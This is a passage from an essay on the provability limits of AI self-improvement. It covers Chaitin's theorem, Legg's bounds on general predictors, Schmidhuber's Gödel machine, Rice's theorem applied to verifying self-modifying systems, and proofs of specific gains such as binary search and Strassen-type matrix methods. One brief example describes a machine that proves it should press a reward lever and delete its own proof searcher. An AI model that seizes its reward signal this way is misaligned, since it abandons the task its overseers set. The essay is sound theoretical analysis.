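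The parent has no way of getting this axiom. No program can produce $r_n$ for every $n$, and the chance that 10,000 coin flips give $r_{10{,}000}$ is $2^{-10{,}000}$. Even with the right strings, the axioms would need to state their complexity precisely. If they only put the complexity of $r_n$ above $n$ minus some multiple of $\log n$, they may no longer be enough to prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. For any statement that Peano arithmetic can't prove, one can choose all but a millionth of the strings of each length so that adding axioms saying each is within 20 bits of incompressible still doesn't make the statement provable.

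New axioms also move the limit without removing it. Given the axiom about $r_n$, Peano arithmetic still can't prove that any string has complexity above $n$ plus a constant. The proof is similar to the one for the parent and its successor. A program reconstructs the enlarged system from $r_n$, searches for a theorem that some string is too complex for the program to produce, and outputs that string. In the coin example, if the successor adopts the new axiom, its text contains enough to list the theorems of its own enlarged system. The parent-relative theorem then applies to the successor in turn, with nearly the same constant.

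### Arguments from what a program can output

The view that complexity limits self-improvement is older than this argument and usually rests on what a program can output. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) lists reasons to doubt recursive self-improvement. The first is that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". De Blanc gave a counterexample in the SL4 discussion that followed this post, but a closed parent can output a machine at most slightly more complex than itself.

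Mahoney did mean closed parents. In a September 2008 post, which Denis (2008) quotes in a reply, he defines recursive self-improvement as using no external information that wasn't available at the start, so he excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. His limit holds under that definition, but the definition leaves out learning from data, which is how most people would expect a program to become more capable.

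His second reason, which bears more directly on certification, is that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. The claim about testing is doubtful. Multiplying two numbers is much easier than factoring their product, so a program that can only multiply can check the answers of one that factors.

Yampolskiy assumes that a more capable system is more complex and repeats the claim about Turing machines. He also gives his own argument, which appears again in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then modifies itself and can. The modification could count as part of the original program's way of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it, which is a contradiction. The argument is correct for a closed parent with unlimited time, but then "able to solve" includes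 every problem the program could solve after modifying itself, and a parent that takes a thousand years to write a fast successor counts as being as capable as that successor. For an open parent, the modification may depend on outside information, so the contradiction no longer follows.

More recent work on certification mostly relies on obstacles other than complexity. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Mahoney's logarithmic bound as a limit on growth, but for certifying a successor it uses Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent system from proving its own soundness. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate that must accept or reject each proposed change. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else, because someone can write a candidate whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision.

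The nearest published use of Chaitin's theorem is about certifying AI behaviour, with no successor involved. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as a single string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output complies with the policy. He proves that for large enough $n$ no sound formal system can prove

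$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

This is correct and follows directly from Chaitin's theorem, since a proof of both halves includes a proof of the second. But it doesn't follow, as Hasan concludes, that no formal system can certify all the compliant cases of high complexity. If the policy is that the output must end in a zero, half of all outputs comply, most of the long compliant ones are highly complex, and $F$ can prove that each of them complies from its last bit.

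Chaitin's informal reading of his own theorem may encourage this mistake. His heuristic principle is that axioms can't prove a theorem more complex than themselves. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) points out that the principle fails if Kolmogorov complexity is the measure. One counterexample is the statement $x = x$, where $x$ is the results of a million coin flips. Any ordinary formal system proves it in one line, although the statement is about a million bits more complex than the axioms need to be. In 2021 Christopher Porter tried to rescue the principle using the results of Bienvenu and colleagues, but he describes the resulting version as significantly weaker.

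## The case that the limit also covers general capability

A parent program can add ten thousand coin flips to its text and become more complex without becoming better at anything. But only a complex program can have certain capabilities. Proving that a successor has one of them also proves that the successor is complex, and a formal system can prove complexity only up to its limit. Legg found such a capability in prediction.

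Legg started from an ideal predictor that Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives the shorter ones more weight. According to *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008), its total error over all time is at most about the number of bits needed to describe the true source of the data. But no program can compute this predictor's guesses. Legg asked whether a predictor that is an ordinary program could be both very general and simple.

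### Predictors and the sequences they learn

Legg's predictors must guess a next bit for every finite string, so a program that runs forever on even one input doesn't count. Each sequence is infinite and is the output of some program. The complexity of a sequence $\omega$, again written $K(\omega)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. As before, a predictor learns $\omega$ if it eventually stops making wrong guesses, and each predictor in $P_n$ learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$.

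By this standard, a very simple predictor can learn very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even if it starts with a million random bits. A slightly longer predictor, which looks for a repeating pattern in the bits so far and guesses that it will continue, learns every sequence that eventually repeats.

Any single sequence is also easy to learn. If a program writes $\omega$, a predictor can count the bits it has seen, run the program until it has written one more bit, and return that bit. This predictor is never wrong about $\omega$ and is only slightly longer than the program. So it seems reasonable to hope for one short predictor that learns every sequence, or at least all those up to some high complexity.

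### The opposite-bit sequence

Legg's short proof that no such predictor exists constructs, for any predictor $p$, a sequence that $p$ gets wrong at every bit. The first bit is the opposite of $p$'s guess on the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of $p$'s guess given the bits so far. For example, if $p$ guesses 0 at the start and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 101010…

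The program that writes this sequence consists of $p$ and a short instruction to flip its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor it defeats:

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c.$$

Here $K(p)$ is the complexity of the function that $p$ computes, and $c$ is the same for every predictor. Now suppose that $p$ belongs to $P_n$. It learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$, but it doesn't learn $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be above $n$. It follows that

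$$K(p) > n - c.$$

A predictor in $P_{2000}$ thus has a complexity of about 2,000 bits or more, however much time and data it gets.

Randomness doesn't help the predictor. If $p$ guesses by chance, a program can estimate the probability of each guess and always write the bit that $p$ is less likely to choose, so $p$ does no better than a coin. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges on every computable sequence, and no program can do this. Extra computing power doesn't remove the limit. A predictor with an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer, could predict sequences that defeat ordinary predictors. But *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that one could then construct new sequences that defeat this predictor, and the same would happen with each stronger one.

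Members of $P_n$ exist for every $n$. Legg builds one from $h$, the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that write infinite sequences. Given the first $k$ bits of a sequence, his predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have written $k + 1$ bits. It then looks for one whose first $k$ bits match the input and returns that program's next bit. Once $k$ is large enough, the $h$ programs that reach $k + 1$ bits are exactly the ones that write forever. They write only finitely many different sequences, so eventually only the right one matches the input. Writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits, so this predictor is only slightly more complex than the minimum.

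A parent could even write down a list that must contain a member of $P_{1000}$. Since $h$ is below $2^{1001}$, the list needs one copy of Legg's predictor for each possible value of $h$. A copy whose value is too high waits forever for programs that don't exist, and one whose value is too low may overlook the sequences that take longest to compute. The parent's difficulty is proving which copy has the correct value.

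### The limit on proof

Legg's second theorem is that for each formal system $F$ there is a number $m$ such that, for every $n$ above $m$, $F$ proves no true statement of the form "$p \in P_n$". The proof follows Chaitin's, but with a search for certified predictors instead of complex strings.

With the made-up figures from Chaitin's proof, a program of 21,015 bits can search for a theorem of the form "$p \in P_{22000}$" and output $p$. Suppose another 500 bits are enough to make the program write the opposite-bit sequence for $p$ instead. If $F$ proves any theorem of this form, a program of 21,515 bits writes a sequence that $p$ gets wrong at every step. That sequence has complexity below 22,000, so $p$ is not in $P_{22000}$ and the theorem is false.

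This can't happen if $F$ is sound. Legg states the theorem for any consistent system able to express "$p \in P_n$", and Legg, Poland and Zeugmann repeat that wording. But the proof in both papers assumes that a statement proved by $F$ is true, which consistency alone doesn't justify. In a toy system with no arithmetic, for example, membership of $P_n$ could be an undefined relation and every statement "$p \in P_n$" an axiom. This system is consistent because it can't refute anything, but it proves every statement of this form, true or false.

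Legg's wording is still correct for any system that a parent would plausibly use. Peano arithmetic can check the finished search and so prove that the search outputs $p$. From "$p \in P_{22000}$" it can prove that $p$ always gives an answer and, by induction, that the opposite-bit sequence goes on forever. It can then prove that $p$ must learn this sequence and that $p$ is always wrong about it. So a system that contains Peano arithmetic and proves "$p \in P_{22000}$" is inconsistent. Robinson arithmetic has no axiom of induction and may be too weak for this argument. If so, the assumption of soundness is necessary.

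Legg estimates, without giving a calculation, that $m$ is "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of system and programming language. In the proof, $m$ is about the length of the search program, and 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes. The rough bound of two kilobytes for set theory should carry over, since the search program needs similar additions to recognise statements about $P_n$. Two kilobytes is far more than Legg's figure but still small, so his conclusion that the limit is low enough to matter doesn't depend on his estimate.

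As with complexity, the bound is higher for a parent whose axioms describe its own long code. But such a parent still can't certify a successor for a level much above the parent's own complexity, which is roughly the highest level the parent could reach itself.

### Reinforcement learners

Legg extends his results to reinforcement learners, programs that choose actions and receive rewards from their surroundings. A learner can't be certain which actions will bring rewards later, so it has to predict them. He concludes that very powerful reinforcement learners must be complex, and that it is impossible to discover extremely powerful ones mathematically.

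The conclusion holds for a learner that has to succeed in every environment up to a given complexity. Any sequence can serve as an environment that shows the learner the bits so far and gives it one point each time it predicts the next bit correctly. A learner that earns every point from some point on, for all sequences of complexity up to $n$, is a predictor in $P_n$, so the theorem applies to it.

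A learner that only has to play chess and poker well doesn't need to be in $P_n$ for any large $n$, so the argument gives no reason to think it must be complex. "Discover" is also too strong a word, because the theorem only rules out a proof. Someone might still write a predictor in $P_{22000}$ by luck, or by a method that doesn't rely on proof. Legg allows for the second possibility when he says that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

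### Other claims with the same limit

Prediction is only one example. Consider any series of claims about programs, one for each $n$, where the $n$th claim is true of a program only if the program's complexity is about $n$ or more. A sound system can't prove the $n$th claim about any program once $n$ is somewhat above the system's limit. If it could, a search program much shorter than $n$ bits would find such a proof and print the program it is about, so that program would be too simple for the claim to be true. If the system can also prove that the claim requires this complexity, then it's enough to assume the system is consistent instead of sound, because from any proof of the claim it could prove a lower bound on complexity that Chaitin's theorem rules out.

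Deciding which programs halt is a capability of this kind. Suppose a program $p$ correctly decides this for every program of up to $n$ bits. A second program can use $p$ to find the ones that halt, run them, and print the first string that none of them outputs. That string has complexity above $n$. The second program consists of $p$, the number $n$ and some fixed instructions, so the complexity of $p$ must be at least about $n$ minus a small multiple of $\log_2 n$.

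For every $n$, there is a program that correctly decides halting for all programs of $n$ bits, since it only needs a finite table of answers. A parent that reasons in set theory may be able to prove that its successor does this for 100-bit programs. If the parent's limit is below about 20,000 bits, it can't prove this of any successor for 22,000-bit programs. The successor could still be correct about any particular program, and the parent could often prove that it is.

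The other example is a contest to name the largest number. Suppose the parent wants to prove that its successor prints a number larger than any number that a program of at most $n$ bits prints. Such a number must have complexity above $n$, since otherwise a program of at most $n$ bits would print it and it would have to be larger than itself. The proof would therefore give a lower bound on complexity, which the parent can prove only while $n$ is within its limit.

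The parent can easily prove, though, that its successor prints a larger number. If the parent prints $N$, the successor can print $N + 1$, and its successor can print $N + 2$. Each of these improvements has a short proof, but none brings the parent closer to proving that the number is larger than everything a 22,000-bit program can print.

The same is true of predictors, because of a trick that Legg uses for a different purpose. A program can run two predictors side by side and always follow the one that has made fewer mistakes so far. It learns every sequence that either of them learns. If only one of them makes finitely many mistakes on a sequence, the program eventually follows that one permanently. If both do, both eventually stop making mistakes, so it no longer matters which one the program follows.

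A parent that can prove that its own predictor $p$ always gives an answer can use this trick to build a more general successor. The second predictor computes the opposite-bit sequence for $p$, so it always predicts that sequence correctly. The combined predictor learns everything that $p$ learns, plus this sequence, which $p$ gets wrong at every step. Peano arithmetic should be able to prove this. So a parent can prove that its successor is strictly more general than itself, and the successor can then do the same. But none of these programs can prove that any predictor in the series belongs to $P_n$ when $n$ is above $m$.

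Legg's theorem therefore matters most to a parent that requires a guarantee at a stated level. How much the parent loses by giving it up depends on what the sequences beyond its reach are like.

### Sequences that take too long to compute

Legg proves that for each $n$ there is a single sequence, with complexity only slightly above $n$, that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. At each step, he finds the short predictor with the fewest mistakes so far and makes the next bit the opposite of its prediction. That predictor then makes another mistake, so the number of mistakes grows without limit for all of them.

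He then shows that sequences like this one are extremely slow to compute. Suppose some program writes $\omega$ and, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every such sequence, no matter how complex.

After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. It keeps the programs whose output has at least $n + 1$ bits and starts with the $n$ bits it has seen. It then takes the first of these in a fixed order, with shorter programs ahead of longer ones, and predicts the next bit of that program's output. If there are none, it guesses 1.

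Some program $q$ writes $\omega$ within the time limit, so once $n$ is large enough, the predictor always keeps $q$. Only finitely many programs come before $q$ in the order. Each of these that doesn't write $\omega$ eventually writes a wrong bit or stops writing, and the predictor drops it permanently. The rest write $\omega$, so their next bit is right. From some point on, every guess is therefore correct.

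This predictor has nothing about $\omega$ built into it, so its length is a constant. It can be in $P_n$ only when $n$ is small, so its opposite-bit sequence must break the time limit. The sequence does break the limit, because a program that writes one of its bits has to simulate the predictor, which at step $n$ runs about $2^{n+1}$ programs for $2^{n+1}$ steps each.

The exact time limit isn't important. Legg notes that $2^{2^n}$ would also work, and Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* states the lemma for any increasing function, though the predictor must be able to compute that function. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore those that exceed every such limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ operations. This is less than $2^{400}$, so any program that writes a sequence the lemma doesn't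 cover must take more steps than that on each of infinitely many bits after the 400th.

The case that the limit covers general capability has a serious weakness. The claim "this program learns every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps" is about as broad as anyone could need in practice. A short program satisfies it, so the claim doesn't imply high complexity. Legg's proof of it is half a page of elementary reasoning that Peano arithmetic should be able to reproduce. A parent that required this much generality of its successor could therefore get a certificate that the successor has it.

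The certificate would have little practical use, though. Legg's short predictor doesn't try a 1,000-bit program until it has read 1,000 bits, and by then each guess takes more than $10^{602}$ steps. His definition of learning ignores the predictor's running time and how many mistakes it makes while learning, so neither his theorem nor the lemma is about practical prediction.

The opposite-bit sequence becomes relevant again if the predictor's own running time counts. Legg observes that flipping a bit takes almost no time, so a predictor with a time limit fails on a sequence that takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictor's guesses. He therefore argues that powerful predictors must be complex even under measures of complexity that include time. Hibbard describes an arms race in computing resources between predictors and evaders, which are programs that write sequences to defeat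 predictors. For any time limit, some predictor learns the sequences of all the evaders that keep to it, and some evader defeats all the predictors that keep to it, so the side with more computing time has the advantage.

But the argument for unprovability does not carry over to these measures. Running every program of at most $n$ bits for a million steps settles whether any of them prints a given string in that time. A formal system can therefore prove lower bounds of any size on this kind of complexity, although the proofs may be extremely long. Chaitin's search program no longer produces a contradiction, because a search that takes longer than a million steps doesn't count as a short description of the string it finds.

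Legg considers several ways to make the problem more realistic. Limiting only the sequences' computation time makes learning trivial because of the short predictor above, and limiting only their memory has the same effect. He suggests limiting both the sequences and the predictors and accounting for how quickly a predictor learns, which he expects to be much harder to analyse.

Legg's paper has also come up in arguments about self-improving AI. In one online discussion, a commenter argued that if people can build an AI smarter than themselves, that AI can probably build a smarter one, and so on. Another commenter didn't doubt that people could create superhuman AI but was less sure about AI that optimizes itself, and quoted as evidence against it Legg's conclusion that mathematical analysis can't be used to discover very powerful predictors.

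A later objection in the exchange was that a sequence must have low complexity if a trivial algorithm can predict it. The reply was that Legg's definition allows any finite number of mistakes. A gigabyte of random data repeated forever has a complexity of about a gigabyte, but a short program can learn it by memorising the first gigabyte and then repeating it.

That reading of the definition is right, but it doesn't answer the point about self-optimizing AI, because the theorem concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A better answer is that an AI can optimize itself without proving that its successor is such a predictor. It would need that proof only if it accepted no lesser improvement, and it could never finish computing the sequences that make the proof impossible anyway.

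## The case that proofs of specific gains escape the limit

Anything Chaitin's search program prints is simple, so his argument reaches a contradiction only if nothing that simple can have the property the program searches for. A proof that a successor searches faster or calculates more accurately than its parent usually concerns a property that simple programs can have, and in those cases the argument produces no contradiction.

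### How much complexity a claim requires

Let $A$ be a claim that is true of some programs and false of others, such as "sorts every list correctly", and write $K(A)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints the claim itself. A program can list the theorems of a sound system $F$ until it reaches one of the form "$p$ satisfies $A$", and then print $p$. Its length is about

$$K(F) + K(A) + c,$$

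where $c$ covers the fixed instructions. So if $F$ certifies $A$ for any program at all, some program of at most this complexity satisfies $A$. If everything that satisfies $A$ is more complex than this, $F$ can't certify it for any program.

Legg's claims run into this bound because they are short to write but only complex programs satisfy them. Changing "$p \in P_{1000}$" to "$p \in P_{22000}$" adds a few bits to the claim but requires about 21,000 more bits in the predictor. A claim of correct sorting avoids the bound because a sorting program of a few hundred or a few thousand bits satisfies it. $F$ can then certify correct sorting for programs of any complexity, including one with the results of a million coin tosses pasted in as a comment. The search program prints only the first certified program it finds, which may well be simple.

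Some provable claims are true only of complex programs. If $w$ is the result of a million coin tosses, only a complex program prints $w$, but $F$ can prove, by checking the run, that a program with $w$ written into it prints $w$. The bound allows this because the claim contains $w$ and so is about a million bits long. Similarly, a parent can certify that a successor returns the right entry from an enormous table of measured travel times, if the claim includes the table.

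A successor doesn't need to be more complex than its parent to give the same answers, since the parent already gives them. If the successor must also take at most half as many steps, the parent no longer qualifies, but a faster program is often no more complex than a slow one.

### A search with 20 comparisons instead of a million

Suppose the parent looks up numbers in a list of 1,000,000 different numbers sorted in increasing order. It compares the wanted number with each item in turn and returns the number's position, or "absent" if it reaches the end. A lookup may therefore need 1,000,000 comparisons.

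The successor uses binary search. It checks the middle item first and returns its position if the item is the wanted number. If the wanted number is smaller, it searches the items before the middle in the same way, and if the number is larger, it searches the items after. When no items are left, it returns "absent".

The parent can prove that, for every $k$, binary search on any such list of at most $2^k - 1$ items gives the parent's answer after at most $k$ comparisons. The proof is by induction. For $k = 0$ the list is empty, and both programs return "absent" without comparing anything.

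Now assume the statement for $k$ and take a list of at most $2^{k+1} - 1$ items, which has at most $2^k - 1$ items on each side of the middle one. If the middle item is the wanted number, both programs return its position, since the number occurs only once. If the wanted number is smaller, it can only appear before the middle item, because the list is in order. The parent's answer then depends only on the items before the middle, and by assumption the successor finds the same answer there with at most $k$ more comparisons, for a total of at most $k + 1$. If the wanted number is larger, the same argument applies to the items after the middle, with the position counted from the start of the whole list.

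Since $2^{20} - 1$ is 1,048,575, the successor needs at most 20 comparisons for a million items. Peano arithmetic is strong enough for the whole proof. The proof doesn't involve $K$ or the length of either program, and it would still be valid if the successor were simpler than the parent.

The proof covers the worst case, and the parent can't extend it to every case, because when the wanted number is the first item, the parent finds it with one comparison and the successor needs about 19. The parent could also prove an average gain. If each item is equally likely to be the wanted one, the parent needs about 500,000 comparisons on average and the successor about 19.

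A comparison count also ignores the limits of the computer's arithmetic. To find the middle of a list, binary search adds the first and last positions and halves the sum. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and in 2006 Joshua Bloch, a designer of Java's standard library, reported that the library's binary search failed on lists of more than about a billion items because the sum exceeded that limit. With a million items the sum never passes two million, so the successor avoids this error. But the parent can prove this only from axioms that describe the computer it runs on.

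### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's design includes such axioms. The machine starts with a proof searcher and a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at it. It receives numerical rewards, and its usual goal is to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

The machine's axioms describe how each instruction changes the hardware's state, what the initial code is, which events bring rewards or penalties, and how the environment may respond. They also state the goal as a formula, the utility function. For a route planner, the reward might be one point for each parcel delivered on time, and the environment axioms would have to cover traffic, which they can do with probabilities. If nobody knows the right probability distribution, Schmidhuber allows a set of possible ones. The machine can hold a full description of its own code without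 circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

The proof searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, rather than simply listing proofs by length. These programs write proofs line by line, and can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current memory. Every line therefore follows from the axioms or from the recorded memory, and the machine can use the result of a calculation it has already run without having to prove it.

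A proof technique can also propose a successor. The machine switches to it once the last line of the proof is what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which has the form

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1).$$

Here $u$ is the expected utility. The theorem specifies a time $t_1$ because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time, and the machine abandons the switch if $t_1$ is too close.

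The right-hand side covers more than the parent's present performance, because $u$ also counts any better successor the parent may find later if it doesn't switch and keeps searching. So the proof about binary search is only one step towards a target theorem. The parent must also prove that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber points out that the parent only needs to show which side is larger, without calculating either. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes a negligible fraction of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove worthwhile.

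Some target theorems have very short proofs. Schmidhuber describes a problem solver that begins with an extremely long set-up phase, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. With suitable axioms, the solver can quickly prove that it should stop the set-up and press the lever. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, leaving a successor that is provably better than its parent and likely much simpler.

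Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative, provided the axioms are consistent. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, since "do not switch" includes all the later alternatives. The machine therefore won't take a small gain that spoils its chance of a larger expected one. There may still be a better program than the successor that the searcher would never reach or could never prove better.

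The theorem needs the target theorems to be true, which consistency alone does not generally guarantee. For example, a consistent parent with the false axiom that $Q$ halts can certify a successor that hangs. Consistency is enough if the machine runs for a known number of steps and the axioms fix exactly how the environment responds, because the system could then refute a false target theorem with a finite calculation. Otherwise, the system needs to be sound. In either case, the gain is real only if the axioms about the environment are true. If the successor will rewrite itself based on its own proofs, the parent also has to reason about those proofs, which raises a further difficulty.

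Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine passes over some real improvements. Even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore any rewrite whose benefit it can't prove. With limited resources, it also misses those whose proofs it can't find within its time and memory. He notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves a target theorem. He argues in defence that humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since people regularly adopt improvements based on test results.

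### Gains that people have certified

Certifying a gain does not require a Gödel machine. A compiler translates a program into machine code, usually rearranging it to run faster. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that whenever it produces machine code, the code behaves as the original program allows. The proof covers every possible C program, and a proof assistant has checked it.

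The proof made a practical difference. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by generating random programs. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

CakeML, a compiler for a version of the language ML, is closer to a program and its successor. Its developers wrote it in the language it compiles, then had it compile itself inside a proof assistant. This produced the successor, a machine-code version that runs directly on the processor, and a theorem that this version computes the same function as the original.

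Both certificates cover only the answers, so the claim that the successor is faster needs separate support, which people normally get by measuring its speed.

Matrix multiplication shows the same gap between the two claims, and the proof of correctness is much simpler. Multiplying two tables of numbers with two rows and two columns takes eight multiplications by the usual method, and Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The top right entry of the result, for example, should be $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. Strassen's method gets it by adding two of its seven products:

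$$(a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22} + a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}) = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}.$$

The two terms with $a_{11}b_{22}$ cancel. Expanding the other three entries in the same way completes the proof for all such matrices. The $a$ terms come before the $b$ terms in every product, so the entries can themselves be matrices, and the method can be applied again inside each block.

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the usual method and 49 by Strassen's method, applied twice. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select among them, found a method that takes 48 but uses complex numbers. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) turned it into one that uses only fractions and works wherever division by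 two is possible. They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result. A method with 47 exists, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

Anyone can check the 48-multiplication method by expanding it. Each of the 16 entries of the result is a combination of the 256 possible products of one $a$ and one $b$, so there are 4,096 coefficients to compare, which a computer can do quickly. This check proves the method correct for infinitely many matrices, and the proof doesn't depend on how AlphaEvolve found the method. A parent program that multiplies matrices could adopt the method based on this proof.

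It might not get any faster, though, because the method also needs additions and multiplications by constants, 315 of them in the first version with fractions. For $n \times n$ matrices, applying that version repeatedly takes about $10.84\,n^{2.7925}$ operations, against $6\,n^{2.8074}$ for an improved form of Strassen's method. Judging by these leading terms alone, it takes fewer operations than Strassen's only when $n$ exceeds about $10^{17}$, and no computer could store a matrix that large.

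Later improvements keep the 48 multiplications and reduce the number of other operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to 204, which lowers the coefficient to 7.375 and the break-even size to about a million. Versions that first convert the matrices to another form lower the coefficient further. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) instead aims for smaller rounding errors, with a coefficient of 9.875. A parent optimizing for speed would choose a different successor from one optimizing for accuracy, and each would need a certificate for the property it optimizes.

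### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, looks like a broader obstacle than Chaitin's, because it covers every non-trivial property that depends only on what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

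*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) includes the standard proof, which reduces Turing's halting problem to the problem of deciding whether a program is correct. Take any program $R$ and write another that runs $R$ and then, once $R$ halts, looks up the wanted number by binary search. The new program answers correctly if $R$ halts and never answers if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell correct lookup programs from incorrect ones could therefore tell which programs halt.

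A parent program can't have a test that accepts every correct draft of a successor and rejects every incorrect one, but it doesn't need one. It can design a successor and its proof together, and discard every draft that has no proof. CompCert works in a similar way. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing, but CompCert never has to compare arbitrary programs, because it builds the second from the first by methods already proved correct.

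A parent that accepts only drafts it can prove correct will sometimes discard a correct one. Consider a program that, given a list of $n$ items, first checks the first $n$ proofs in $F$ for a contradiction. If it finds one, it returns a wrong answer, and otherwise it does a binary search. If $F$ is consistent, this program is always right. But to prove it right for every list, $F$ would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for any consistent $F$ with enough arithmetic. Plain binary search computes the same function and has a short proof of correctness. The first program lacks a proof only because of how it is written, and a parent that needs a proof would leave out the pointless check.

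If the claim covers only lists of at most a million items, even the awkward version has a proof, because $F$ can check that the first million proofs contain no contradiction. Schmidhuber makes the general point that a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events, so the infinite range of inputs in Rice's theorem is mostly irrelevant to it.

Schmidhuber concedes too much, however, when he says that by Rice's standard only trivial improvements may be provably useful. Looking up numbers correctly is non-trivial by that standard, since some programs do it and others don't, and the induction above proves that binary search does. He gives a better answer in another paper, where he replies that the machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness is undecidable.

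### Verifying a system that keeps changing

A June 2026 preprint by Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. He represents self-modification as a fixed computable rule that turns any program into its successor, and asks whether a safety property survives the change. The rule must destroy the property in at least one program that has it, must not give it to the program that never answers, and must have an effect that depends only on what a program computes. He proves that for any such rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule leaves that program's safety status unchanged.

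The proof is correct, but it doesn't support his conclusion that one can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A small example that meets all his conditions shows why. Let the property be that a program gives an answer on every input. Under the rule, the successor first computes the parent's answer to the input 0. If that answer is 0, the successor hangs. Otherwise it returns one more than the parent's answer to the input it received.

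The rule fails to preserve the property for the program that always answers 0. The theorem therefore applies, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves it. But if we start with the program that always answers 1, its successors always answer 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each computes a function that none of the earlier programs computed, and a one-line induction proves that all of them always answer.

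Gumbau Mezquita's argument goes wrong in one step, the claim that an algorithm able to certify each stage of one such series would decide the question his theorem shows to be undecidable. The algorithm would decide that question only for the programs in the series, while the theorem is about all programs.

Gumbau Mezquita also discusses ways around his theorem. One is to restrict the rule to a small set of permitted changes, so that it may never destroy the property. The theorem then doesn't apply, but the system loses some of its capacity to improve. Another is to make the system attach a proof to each change and wait while a simple program checks it. He objects, correctly, that nothing guarantees that the system will get a new certificate. But a parent that can't get one doesn't have to switch, and it keeps the certificate it already has. As he says, the system then can't make safe changes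 whose proofs are too long, a limitation Schmidhuber also accepts.

The preprint also shows that when a verifier checks a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs at each stage, some changing system passes every check while always failing on an input that wasn't checked. This is a serious objection to relying on tests, but it doesn't affect a verifier that checks a proof about the code, because such a proof can cover every input, as the induction for binary search covers every list.

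### True gains that the parent can't prove

A claim that avoids Chaitin's limit may still be unprovable. Suppose the parent takes an even number above 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes, by trying the primes one after another. A proposed successor always answers "yes". It is simpler and much faster than the parent, and it gives the same answers if Goldbach's conjecture is true. To certify the successor for all inputs, the parent has to prove the conjecture, which may be impossible from its axioms. It could certify the successor for a limited range by checking every even number in that range. Computers have checked the conjecture this way up to $4 \times 10^{18}$.

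The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed that some tasks have no fastest program, because every program for them has an alternative that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Schmidhuber cites this result as a limit on his machine. Blum also showed that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program for such a task and always produce such an alternative. A parent program could therefore have endless possible improvements and no general method for finding them, although it might still find and certify some.

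Even when a proof exists, the parent has to find it in time. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher gives each proof technique a share of the running time equal to the probability it assigns that technique. A technique of 100 instructions, each chosen from 16 equally likely ones, gets one part in $16^{100}$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. Before that technique runs for a single step, the search could take more steps than Lloyd estimates for the whole history of the universe. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher's order of complexity is optimal, but that result ignores factors that don't grow with the difficulty of the task, including this one of about $10^{120}$.

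Better starting probabilities would shorten the search. Schmidhuber suggests reusing techniques that have already produced a target theorem, and the machine may also rewrite the searcher. But the original searcher has to find the first rewrite, so whoever builds the machine must choose good starting probabilities.

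## Does a more powerful successor have to be more complex?

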